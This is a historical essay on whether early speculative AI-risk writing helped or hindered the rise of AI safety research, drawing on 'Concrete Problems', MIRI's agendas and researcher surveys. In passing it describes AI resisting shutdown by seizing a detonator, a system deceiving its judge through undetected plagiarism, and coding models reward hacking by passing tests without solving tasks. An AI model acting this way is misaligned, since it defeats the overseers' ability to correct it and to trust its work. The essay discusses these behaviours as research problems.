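Defenders of the groundwork claim can argue that the early writers saw these neglected problems first. Defenders of the independence claim can reply, citing the paper, that researchers may have paid these problems so little attention because side effects matter more in complex environments and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. More capable agents would eventually have made the problems hard to ignore. Both arguments are plausible. Together they suggest that without the speculative writing,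 an agenda covering safe exploration, distributional shift and some examples of reward hacking could still have appeared in 2016. It would have looked more like a review of reliability in machine learning, and might not have treated harmful goals as a separate subject.

### MIRI's own agendas

"Concrete Problems" can be compared with the technical agendas that MIRI, which belonged to the speculative tradition, was writing at about the same time. For MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few people were studying and that researchers could start on immediately. They left out program verification, though they considered it crucial, because an active community was already working on it. They also wanted problems that were specific to safety and that nobody could safely leave to a future AI.

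This led them a long way from machine learning. They asked, for example, how an agent can be confident in a successor more intelligent than itself. It can't work out everything the successor would do, since it would then be just as intelligent. It might reason that the successor thinks as it does and that its own reasoning is sound, but results in mathematical logic show that this kind of argument leads to contradictions. A machine learning student in 2014 would have found little here to test on a neural network.

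Even so, three parts of the 2014 agenda resemble problems in the 2016 paper. The work on realistic models of the world is related to reward hacking. "Ambiguity identification", or noticing what the training data leave open, is related to distributional shift. "Domesticity", or giving an agent a reason to have little impact, is related to avoiding negative side effects. Soares and Fallenstein asked how anyone could tell a machine not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical.

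In May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems", MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of at least the next year on a new agenda for machine learning. The agenda appeared in July, with eight topics. A chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) matches four of them, sometimes very roughly, with problems in "Concrete Problems":

- impact measures with negative side effects;
- generalizable environmental goals with reward hacking;
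- informed oversight with scalable oversight;
- inductive ambiguity identification with distributional shift.

Safe exploration is on the chart without a counterpart.

The overlap is not good evidence that MIRI influenced the paper, because MIRI was also getting ideas from the paper's coauthors. Taylor and colleagues thanked Christiano, and to a lesser extent Amodei and Olah, for seeding many of their initial ideas. The 2014 agenda is better evidence of what MIRI had thought of beforehand.

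The matching problems also differ in what would count as a solution. Scalable oversight deals with scarce human feedback, while informed oversight deals with a machine that may deceive its supervisor even when feedback is plentiful. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that writes novels, which might be less intelligent than its human judge and still get away with plagiarism, because copying a book is easier than discovering that someone has copied it. Christiano had suggested training such a system to also produce a report that would help the judge, perhaps by listing the works it had drawn on. Taylor and colleagues didn't know what such a report would need to contain in general.

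Early writers on AI risk also wanted strong guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. Few machine learning methods come close to this, and those that do make strict assumptions. "Concrete Problems" set much more modest goals. For example, a student could hide 90% of an agent's rewards, see how well it learned, and publish the result.

Later researchers used both agendas, though in different ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed that agents learn a reward function from a user's feedback, drew on "Concrete Problems" and on MIRI's agendas of 2014 and 2016. Experiments tended to follow the style of "Concrete Problems". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a task in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated worlds, that requires an agent to reach its destination without making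 an irreversible change. The task resembles the toy environment of blocks and vases that Amodei and colleagues had proposed.

The same guide calls "Concrete Problems" a landmark, but places its five problems in a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. "Concrete Problems" had tried to avoid having to discuss those risks. Within five years, at least some readers had connected the five problems to them again.

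These examples fit the view that the machine learning framing helped the problems spread. But the agendas differed in more than framing. Researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI had more standing with machine learning researchers than MIRI did, and might have attracted readers to a more abstract list too. People from the speculative tradition also remained involved after the experiments began. Armstrong, for example, gave feedback on drafts of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a technical paper that cites "Concrete Problems".

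Reward hacking and scalable oversight are probably the most active of the five problems in 2025–26, although one of Anthropic's founders thought the list as a whole had not held up well. Language models that learn to program through reinforcement learning can earn reward by passing tests without solving the task, and people find it increasingly hard to check the models' work. Distributional shift remains a large research area. Side effects and safe exploration receive less attention under those names, but both problems arise when a software agent is allowed to delete files.

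### What the references leave out

The people who chose the 2016 paper's references were also the ones who most wanted machine learning researchers to accept it, so they had a reason to cite respectable work and say less about anything that might put readers off. They could do this without saying anything false, because a problem that matters for a future catastrophe usually matters for smaller accidents too. An author can justify studying it by those accidents alone, even if the catastrophe was what made it interesting.

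"Concrete Problems" suggests "variable indifference" as one remedy for reward hacking, but cites no source for the idea. It means making an agent pursue some things without trying to influence others, such as its own reward function. Armstrong (2010) had described something similar in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent instead. Amodei and colleagues knew his report, because they cited it elsewhere in the paper as an example of work by the Future of Humanity Institute.

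*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not cite MIRI's 2014 agenda, although the agenda covers three related topics. The omission may have been tact, or the authors may have found other sources more useful. They were more open about their own informal writing, saying that Steinhardt's 2015 essay and Christiano's blog had "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". A strict count of speculative references excludes both, although the authors credited these two sources most directly as influences.

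References can also make an influence look greater than it was. Authors cite people who have helped them, or add sources late to show that they know the literature. Amodei and colleagues thanked Orseau and Jessica Taylor, lead author on MIRI's 2016 agenda, and cited work by each of them. The ten speculative references that appear only in the introduction or the survey may have been included more out of politeness than because they influenced the paper.

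The paper also contains plain citation mistakes. For a standard econometric method, it cites a chapter on networks from a handbook of economic sociology, probably because somebody confused two authors called Powell. One wrong reference among 170 makes no difference, but one would matter more in the section on side effects, which has only twelve.

If the 2016 paper tactfully omitted some speculative sources, that would mostly strengthen the case that side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight owed something to the speculative writing. It would strengthen the case much less for safe exploration and distributional shift. Even if the authors first heard about those two problems from Yudkowsky, other researchers had already developed methods for studying them and had practical reasons to continue.

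## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' reactions

"Concrete Problems" had six authors, who were closer to the speculative writers than most people in machine learning were, so its references are a poor guide to how the rest of the field felt. The annoyance in Montreal and the laughter in Phoenix are not much better as evidence, because a loud minority could account for both. Nobody seems to have surveyed machine learning researchers about the early writing in 2010, when the answers would have been most useful. But there is a survey from the weeks in which "Concrete Problems" appeared.

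### Support for safety research since 2016

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. It ran the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical in the first three rounds, which makes the answers comparable over time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the fourth round.

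In the table, "want more" is the share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more or much more priority. The last column gives the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want more | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 48% | 2061 |
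| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

Grace and colleagues ran the first survey in May and June 2016. That June, Amodei and colleagues published a paper that was careful not to alarm its readers. Yet nearly half of the respondents already wanted more safety research, and only 12% wanted less. This counts against any version of the poisoned-well claim in which most of the field was hostile to the subject. But the question defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than at making it more capable, and its examples ranged from making programs easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risk. A respondent who thought Bostrom was a crank could still have sincerely wanted more of it.

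A narrower question in the survey quoted an argument by Russell that a machine pursuing a slightly wrong goal may do great damage to everything the goal leaves out. This is close to the central argument of the speculative writing, but attributed to a respected computer scientist. About 70% of respondents in 2016 thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but most also thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. They had put the subject off without being hostile to it, which leaves a research agenda just as short of researchers as hostility would.

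Support for safety research rose by 21 points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date of human-level machines moved by only two years. Over the next year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that date moved twelve years earlier, but support rose by only one point. If researchers had come to support safety research because they saw powerful AI approaching, support would probably have risen more in the second period than in the first. Perhaps the years of experimental safety work that followed "Concrete Problems" made the subject respectable. Or perhaps researchers saw more systems fail in use, which gave them a reason to want safety research even if they didn't expect human-level machines any sooner. AI Impacts also drew a new sample each time from a fast-growing field, and expanded from two conferences to six venues in 2023, so newcomers may account for more of the rise than people who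 changed their minds.

Respondents' estimates of the danger changed less. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Portfolio reports that in 2024 the median on a general question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%. Wording makes little difference, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, because three of the four versions of the question asked in 2023 produced medians of 5% and the other produced 10%. AI Impacts also found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought a good outcome from human-level AI more likely than a bad one, and that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

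But researchers who acknowledge a danger when asked about it may rarely think about it otherwise. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern. Even in the 2024 survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-made disinformation, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote most about. Most respondents seem neither to have taken up the speculative case nor to have been irritated by it.

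### Who answers such surveys

In each round, a smaller share of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited sent a reply. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, from which it removed people it had invited by mistake. The silent majority could change the picture completely. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone who replied in 2016 answered the question on safety research. Then

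0.21 × 0.48 ≈ 0.10

so about 10% of the people invited are known to have wanted more of it. The true share could lie anywhere between that 10%, if all the others disagreed, and 89%, if they all agreed. The same sum for 2024 gives a range from 7% to 97%.

There are reasons to suspect that the researchers who answer surveys about AI are not fully representative. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader argued that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These could be the same bias, because people who expect a great deal of AI may well also fear it more.

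*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts' paper on the 2023 round, checked for nonresponse bias by comparing the groups it could identify, and found that most had replied at similar rates. No such check can cover researchers who were hostile to MIRI. Christiano helped to found AI Impacts, and MIRI hosted it in its early years, so a researcher who despised MIRI and knew of the connection had a good reason to ignore the invitation. That researcher would then be missing from the figures because of the attitude they are supposed to measure. The surveys can therefore show that many researchers were open to safety work in 2016, but not that few were hostile.

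### How many had met the writing

AI Impacts did not ask whether respondents had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Severin Field came closer in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. In that survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name Bostrom's readers use for the tendency Omohundro illustrated with his chess robot. Anyone who reads much of the speculative literature is likely to meet this idea. Most of Field's experts had therefore apparently come to think that catastrophic risks deserve concern without reading much of that literature, or at least without remembering it.

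Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, most of whom had recently published papers at the main machine learning conferences. More of them had heard of "AI safety" than of "AI alignment", the term more closely associated with the early writers. Gates explained the main arguments and asked for a response, and the researchers split over whether a machine would end up with goals its designers had not intended and whether it would resist being switched off. These interviews are about the closest anyone has come to observing how researchers respond to the speculative arguments themselves, apart from their reputation. Many disagreed with the arguments, mostly giving reasons. But people are polite in interviews, and by 2022 these researchers had seen far more impressive machines than Omohundro's audience had in 2008.

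In 2023, a philosopher whose girlfriend had just returned from a major machine learning conference wrote online that, by her estimate, less than an eighteenth of the content dealt with safety, and that nobody there mentioned LessWrong or MIRI, even to attack them. When the philosopher had raised their ideas with people in the field, they usually answered that it was unclear how any of it would work in mathematics or code, and many thought it not rigorous enough even to disprove. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, saying that the researchers at the conference mostly knew MIRI's kind of work and thought it a dead end. This participant added that companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were doing a newer kind of safety research, on neural networks, and seemed to be making more progress than the academics. A second-hand report of one conference isn't enough to establish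 whether researchers were unaware of MIRI's work or had rejected it.

Kaufman, too, had met machine learning researchers in 2017 who did not know that anyone was working on the risks of superintelligence. If such ignorance was common, it limits how much harm the writing can have done, because a text cannot directly deter someone who has never come across it. More exactly:

deterred researchers ≤ potential safety researchers × share of them with exposure

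Exposure here means having encountered either the writing or its reputation. Suppose that 50 machine learning researchers would have taken up safety if nothing had put them off. Suppose also that 21% of them were exposed, a figure borrowed from Field and used here for a different purpose. The writing could then have deterred at most ten of them, even if it put off everyone exposed.

This ceiling is probably too low. The 50 are the people most likely to have looked for material on AI risk, and if 60% of them had found it, the ceiling would rise to 30. People can also pick up an impression of the writing without reading it. A student who has never heard of instrumental convergence may have seen a newspaper story about killer robots, or seen a supervisor dismiss one. Field's figure is also from long after 2016. Exposure may have been lower in 2016, before the subject became famous, or higher,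 since the field was smaller and *Superintelligence* was in the news.

Low awareness also weakens the groundwork claim, because writing can't directly recruit people it never reached. But the work of even a few recruits is visible. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, three of whom had ties to the speculative writers. No survey would detect the loss of ten researchers from a field of thousands, yet those ten could have written a similar paper.

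Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. This is some evidence against the poisoned-well claim, because if reading the literature commonly put people off, we would expect many unconcerned experts to be well informed. The evidence is limited because people who are already worried read more, and a researcher who gave up on the subject after one bad page would have learned few of its concepts.

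### What researchers disliked

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists insults from critics of the speculative writing, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "alchemists". Yudkowsky had used much the same insult as "alchemists" against neural network enthusiasts. Yampolskiy took the phrases in the list from published attacks, some by people outside AI, such as a web developer, so the list doesn't measure opinion among machine learning researchers. He is also partisan and compares the more extreme sceptics to climate change deniers.

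One of his explanations for the scepticism fits the poisoned-well claim. He thinks some critics had met only the weaker arguments for AI risk, found them easy to dismiss, and felt entitled to dismiss the rest. Another of his examples is a poor fit. After a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors because they were worried about the effect on future funding for AI research. A more polite paper would not have removed that worry, because any persuasive warning that AI was dangerous would have threatened funding, and a warning from someone more credible might have threatened it more.

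Russell made much the same case with far better credentials and still met resistance. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell says that when a technical audience first hears about the danger, some deny that it can be a real problem, some admit the problem but argue against trying to solve it, and some offer an instant solution. So a good part of the resistance did not depend on who was speaking, but some of it did. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019. He called himself a convert to its concerns and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists", the kind of advocate that the poisoned-well claim blames. An endorsement on a book jacket is advertising, but Pearl chose to praise Russell through that contrast.

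In one small study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns had 28 machine learning researchers read and rate introductions to AI risk. They preferred texts written by and for machine learning researchers, and liked technical material better than philosophical material. Essays by Steinhardt were among the favourites. He had advised MIRI to adopt something like this style eight years earlier, and on this point his advice looks sound. The study supports the idea that a different style would have won more people over, but 28 readers is a very small sample and most of the texts were recent. The ratings also don't show whether the actual style drove anyone out of the field.

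### Whether the reaction lasted

Yoshua Bengio is the most important person known to have reversed his position. In 2014 and 2015 he played down the danger on the radio and argued with Krueger about it. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Krueger says he initiated the statement.

Bengio says ChatGPT changed his mind. He had expected human-level AI to be a long way off, but the new systems made him think that it might be close and that nobody knew how to control it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying in a TED talk, "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries". He has also said that researchers who have spent their careers on AI don't want to believe their work could be disastrous, so they find reasons not to think about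 it.

Bengio does not say that Yudkowsky's tone or Bostrom's reputation had kept him away, although people do not always know what has put them off. The arguments alone did not persuade him, since Krueger had made them to him at length about eight years before. But they may still have mattered, because someone who has already heard why a capable machine might resist being switched off can recognise the problem quickly once capable machines arrive. Without them, Bengio might have needed longer or worried about something else. His account is compatible with that, but the change he reports is in his estimate of when powerful AI would come.

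Geoffrey Hinton, whose work with Bengio helped to found deep learning, never quite dismissed the danger. In 2015 he told Bostrom that he did not expect machines of this kind before about 2070, and he was pessimistic about what governments would do with them. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and because he now thought it was much nearer. In September 2026, according to International Business Times, he called a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". The same progress did not persuade Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men and continued to dismiss the danger.

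Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gives a better idea of how being deterred might feel. He had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006, so he had long been exposed to their ideas. In *Book Review*, a blog post from October 2019, he recalled being "repelled" by what he saw as the cultish side of their community. He once thought of renaming his blog "More Wrong" to make fun of them. The community's manner was only part of his reason for keeping away, because he also considered climate change far more urgent than paperclip maximisers.

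By 2019 Aaronson had moved much closer, and he gave four reasons. The community had stood by him during a painful online quarrel. Progress in deep learning had made human-level AI in his lifetime seem possible. He admired another of the community's writers, Scott Alexander, who was full of doubts and did not seem like a cult leader. And people working on AI risk had begun to publish papers with approachable problems, around the time his former student Paul Christiano left quantum computing to work on AI risk. In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI.

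Aaronson's case is close to a documented example of a deterred researcher, though the deterrence wore off. It also illustrates why nobody can isolate the cause, since better machines, better papers, a more likeable advocate and personal loyalty all arrived within a few years of each other. Aaronson could not have said how much each one mattered, and he might have kept to quantum computing until 2022 anyway, since he was very good at it.

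Academic caution has lasted longer than much of the ridicule. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls a meeting less than a decade earlier at which a young woman began by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. The academic was taken aback, and blames the AI winters for the field's dislike of such questions, but now writes about machines that improve themselves. The academic says that AI researchers in universities remain somewhat cautious, but that the subject no longer requires much speculation because so many capabilities already exist.

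Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar division. They interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Such automation is the first step of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Krueger has argued for this concern since he was a student, and researchers who agreed to talk to his team may have been more likely than most to share it.

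All these changes happened while AI was improving quickly, so we can't tell from them how long the early writing's reputation would have lasted otherwise. If AI had stagnated after 2016, perhaps jokes about Bostrom would have been just as common ten years later. Or perhaps "Concrete Problems" and the papers after it would have made safety respectable on their own. The early rise in AI Impacts' figures is slight evidence for this second possibility.

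In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many were presumably the kind of technical people Yudkowsky had once seemed to be warning off, so it would be difficult to argue that the early hostility kept them out of the field permanently. But signing a letter takes far less commitment than years of safety research, and many signatories may have been too young in 2014 to have an opinion about *Superintelligence*. The poisoned-well claim also requires much less than permanent damage. A researcher who stayed away in 2010 and came back in 2022 would still have missed the years when a first research agenda had yet to be written.

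## Why the surviving testimony misleads

Aaronson could explain what had once put him off because he came back. Someone who read Yudkowsky's 2003 recruitment page as a student, laughed, and went into computer vision does not appear on any list of people who nearly worked on AI safety, and may not remember the page after twenty years.

Much of what people say about the early writing suffers from selection bias, which arises when the people or cases we can observe differ systematically from those we can't. One form is survivorship bias, in which we count only the people who stayed or the efforts that succeeded. Some of these distortions make the writing look better than it was, and others make it look worse.

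### Who is left to interview

According to Transformer, prominent researchers call Yudkowsky's writing formative. These researchers can tell an interviewer what they read and when. Nobody can interview the researchers whom such writing deterred, because they work on something else and nobody knows who they are. Asking safety researchers about their careers therefore favours the claim that the early writing laid the groundwork for the field, even if they all answer honestly.

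The result also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. One contributor to an online discussion listed noteworthy academic groups and thought that Steinhardt's had some connection to the LessWrong community, while Aleksander Madry's at MIT and Percy Liang's at Stanford perhaps had less. A researcher who studies why classifiers fail on unfamiliar images may be working on a problem from "Concrete Problems" without having read Yudkowsky. An interviewer who looks for safety researchers through LessWrong will miss such people and overestimate the share who credit the early writing.

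But testimony can also understate the writing's influence. Transformer credits a handful of established academics with bringing alignment to mainstream machine learning researchers in the decade or so after Yudkowsky founded MIRI. A student who joined the field after hearing one of them lecture would name the lecturer, and might not know where the lecturer had first come across the argument.

People who stayed in the field may also keep their complaints to themselves. After Yudkowsky published "List of Lethalities", his reasons to expect disaster from AI, one reader wrote a list of disagreements but kept it private. Another asked why, and wondered whether people worried about how others would react to such criticism. If many do, praise for the early writers is easier to find than complaints, even among those who stayed.

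### A field of 1,000 researchers

A hypothetical example shows how far testimony can mislead. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are exposed to the speculative writing or its reputation. Suppose 4% of any group would take up safety research unprompted. Without the writing, 40 people would join: 12 of the 300 and 28 of the other 700.

The writing can draw in some of the 300 people who would otherwise have done something else, and it can deter some of the 12. We assume that everyone it drew in says so when asked, and that nobody else credits it.

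| Case | Drawn in | Deterred | Total who join | Net effect | Share of joiners who credit the writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 50 | +10 | 20% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 25% |
| C | 10 | 12 | 38 | −2 | 26% |

In case A the writing does nothing but good, and a fifth of safety researchers credit it. In case C the field would have been slightly larger without it, yet more than a quarter credit it. The same ten people owe their careers to the writing in every case. They become a larger share of the field as the writing deters more of the people who would have been their colleagues:

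share who credit the writing = drawn in / (40 + drawn in − deterred)

Deterred researchers only make the bottom of this fraction smaller, so each one raises the share.

The distortion is worse if the interviewer talks only to safety researchers who know the writing. In case A, 10 of the 22 credit it, or 45%. In case B, 10 of the 12 do, or 83%. In case C, the writing deterred everyone exposed to it who would have joined the field without it, so all 10 who remain credit it, even though it made the field smaller.

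A high share isn't a sign of harm either. If the writing drew in 13 people and deterred nobody, 13 of 53 would credit it, again about 25%. The same survey result is therefore consistent with both a substantial gain and no net effect.

Comparing how often exposed and unexposed researchers join works much better in this example:

| Case | Exposed researchers who join | Unexposed researchers who join |
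|---|---|---|
| A | 22 of 300 (7.3%) | 28 of 700 (4%) |
| B | 12 of 300 (4%) | 28 of 700 (4%) |
| C | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 28 of 700 (4%) |

These rates fall as the net effect falls, and they also show its size. At the unexposed rate of 4%, 12 of the 300 exposed researchers would have joined, so the 22 who join in case A are a gain of ten and the 10 who join in case C a loss of two. The comparison works because it includes the people who did not join. But it requires data on which of them had encountered the writing, and the big surveys of AI researchers never included that question.

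### When interested people seek the writing out

Even complete records on all 1,000 researchers might not show whether the early writing led people into safety research. Comparing those who had read it with those who hadn't is fair only if both groups were equally likely to join the field beforehand. They may not have been, because people choose what they read, and prior interest leads people both to look up Yudkowsky and to take up safety research. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

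Suppose again that 300 of the 1,000 are exposed and 40 would join unprompted, but that 30 of those 40 are among the 300 because they went looking for material on AI risk. If the writing has no effect, 30 of the 300 exposed researchers join, or 10%, compared with 10 of the 700 others, or 1.4%. Exposed researchers are then seven times as likely to join, only because those already inclined to join were more likely to seek out the writing.

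Now suppose the writing draws in ten people and deters all 30 of those who came looking, so 20 people join the field instead of 40. Yet 3.3% of exposed researchers join, still more than twice the rate among the unexposed, and half of the remaining safety researchers credit the writing.

Confounding can also make the writing look harmful. Some researchers hear of it only from a supervisor who mocks it. A safety project would have been hard to start in their laboratories anyway, so they would enter safety research less often than others even if the mockery had no effect. The overall error could favour either the groundwork claim or the poisoned-well claim, depending on how most people came across the writing. Nobody knows how most AI researchers came across it between 2000 and 2014.

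Nobody seems to have measured how interested researchers were at the time, so comparing only those who were equally interested to begin with would rely on what they now say about how they felt then.

### What people remember

People tend to remember events differently once they know the outcome. One form of this is hindsight bias, in which an outcome seems more predictable after it has happened. AI safety is now a large and well-known field, so a researcher who read half of *Superintelligence* in 2014 and took up safety in 2019 may remember the book as a turning point. If AI had stalled, the same person might remember it only as an odd book. Such memories favour the claim that early speculative writing laid the groundwork for safety research.

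Hindsight can also favour the independence claim. Now that chatbots are widely used, people can easily assume that somebody would have noticed the dangers of powerful AI sooner or later. They will find it much harder to imagine how strange the idea sounded to Krueger's labmates, who stared at him over their drinks.

Documents from before the outcome was clear are less vulnerable to either error. One is MIRI's transcript of the 2013 argument with Amodei and Steinhardt. Another is Conn's interview with Amodei two months after "Concrete Problems", when nobody could know how many people would cite the paper. Anthropic filmed its founders' conversation years later, when they ran a leading AI company. If the later recollections conflict with the earlier documents, the documents deserve more weight, though people also had reasons to be selective in 2016.

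### Ideas that led nowhere

Before the 2003 recruitment page, Yudkowsky's group had tried to develop Flare, a programming language for building AI. Kaufman recalled in a footnote that its promoters expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could. By the time of the recruitment page, they expected to use Java. People who discuss the early writers' influence on machine learning seldom mention Flare, but they do mention wireheading and reduced impact, which "Concrete Problems" took up.

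The parapsychologist Joseph Banks Rhine made a similar mistake. He believed a few people had extrasensory perception because they guessed hidden cards correctly too often for luck to explain. Critics objected that he had started with many more people and set aside those who guessed badly. If enough people guess, some will do well by chance. A large speculative literature is likewise bound to contain some passages that resemble later research problems.

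Tracing the five problems in "Concrete Problems" back to earlier sources is misleading because it starts with the ideas that succeeded. A fairer count would start with everything the speculative writers proposed and measure how much of it contributed to later research. The failures would include Flare and the 2001 goal systems that Yudkowsky now considers obsolete. Other ideas would be hard to score, because an idea that can't yet be tested can't be counted as a failure. One critic on LessWrong complained that many standard alignment ideas yield no testable predictions until AI has begun its rapid rise to superhuman ability.

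Forgetting the failures makes the early writers look more far-sighted than they were, which makes the groundwork claim look stronger. But the claim doesn't require a high success rate. If one idea in fifty led Christiano to think of scalable oversight as a safety problem, that may have been enough. The other forty-nine matter because they took up people's time and some gave critics something to laugh at.

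People also forget where successful ideas came from. Selman could put "Friendly AI" on a slide next to Russell's name without mentioning Yudkowsky. This makes the independence claim look more plausible, because an idea seems to have always been common sense once people forget who came up with it.

### Asking only about fields that grew

If AI safety had remained a hobby, nobody would be asking whether the early writing helped or hindered it. Suppose five subjects each begin with alarming speculation. One becomes a respectable science, and the other four get such a bad name that researchers avoid them for a generation. Later writers will ask how the successful one began and find that speculation came first. They may conclude that speculation is a good way to start a science, because they have little reason to study the other four.

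The growth of AI safety shows that the early writing did not make the subject permanently untouchable, but it is weak evidence on whether the writing helped. The field could be about this large by 2026 whether the writing had started it early, delayed it by three years or had no effect. Complaints about lost years can also seem petty when the field is flourishing, which gives an unearned advantage to the claim that the writing laid the groundwork.

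### Reasons to tell the story a certain way

The founders of a research agenda have a reason to describe earlier work as wild, because it makes them look like the ones who brought rigour to the subject. Anthropic's founders fit this pattern when they recall how strange safety seemed in 2016, and they now run a company whose customers may prefer a sensible supplier. They therefore have a reason to favour the claim that early speculative writing poisoned the well. They also have some reason to favour the claim that safety research arose independently of that writing, because founders who credit brittle software for their interest owe less to anybody else.

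Admirers of Yudkowsky have the opposite motive, because if everyone in the field is "downstream" of him, then his early readers were right to follow him when doing so was unfashionable.

A speaker's motive is a good reason to look for statements that go against their interest, though it doesn't make their other statements false. Bostrom gained nothing by telling Open Philanthropy that research with near-term relevance would probably get funding anyway. The Anthropic founder who said that the list in "Concrete Problems" had not held up well was criticizing his own paper. Both remarks deserve more weight than Gwern's praise of Yudkowsky or a founder's memory of how few people took safety seriously.

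### Who speaks up

Anger makes a better story than indifference, so people are more likely to remember and repeat it, which favours the poisoned-well claim. Omohundro remembered the listeners who stood up, red in the face, and shouted, but had less reason to remember those who checked their email. Similarly, people quote the researcher in Kaufman's post who called the recruitment page the work of a crank, although many of the others Kaufman spoke to had never heard of the subject.

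Anger is also a poor measure of deterrence. Someone who shouts at a lecture on AI risk was probably not about to work on it. A deterred researcher is more likely to have looked at a few pages, felt embarrassed, and quietly chosen another topic. Loud critics therefore make the field seem more hostile than it was. They are also little help in estimating how many researchers the writing deterred, which could be more or fewer than their anger suggests.

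Informed sceptics may also be quiet because they would have to learn a new vocabulary to argue their case. Robin Hanson has pointed out that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, which doubtful outsiders seldom bother to learn. The outsiders who do speak up then attack the general plausibility of the belief rather than the detailed arguments for it. Supporters can conclude that nobody ever had a detailed objection, even though some researchers may have had one and decided that learning the vocabulary was too much work.

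### The economist who left

A public quarrel on Twitter between Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies AI alignment at MIT, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, involves several of these biases. It lasted about five days, probably in 2025, judging by one participant's reference to the two years or so since GPT-4 came out and Hadfield-Menell's to the decade since his 2016 paper.

Hadfield-Menell accused the LessWrong community of keeping out people with different intellectual approaches. His first example was an economist who, when the subject was still young, published a paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. The paper argued that if x, then y, which readers could take to mean that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky believed. According to Hadfield-Menell, readers kept objecting that x was false and never discussed what would follow if it were true. The economist contacted Hadfield-Menell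 to ask what the point of engaging was. As far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never considered alignment again.

Habryka asked for a link so that people could judge the discussion for themselves. Hadfield-Menell refused because it would identify the economist. Habryka guessed that the story largely misrepresented what had happened. He thought LessWrong's readers were unusually good at distinguishing "if X then Y" from "X and Y", and he had learned as a moderator that an aggrieved person's summary is rarely fair to both sides. He later added that the economist probably had not deserved the response he got. Jan Kulveit, who posts on the site, found the story plausible and cited a dismissive comment that Yudkowsky had left on one of his own posts. Habryka agreed that the comment was rude but did not think it confused "if X then Y" with "X and Y".

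The economist is one of very few people reported to have left for good, and outsiders can't check the story. Hadfield-Menell had a decent reason to withhold the name, but without it nobody can read the paper or the replies, or ask the economist what happened. We know of him only because he complained to someone who stayed. Even if every detail is right, he might have left anyway, since academics often write one paper on a subject and then move on.

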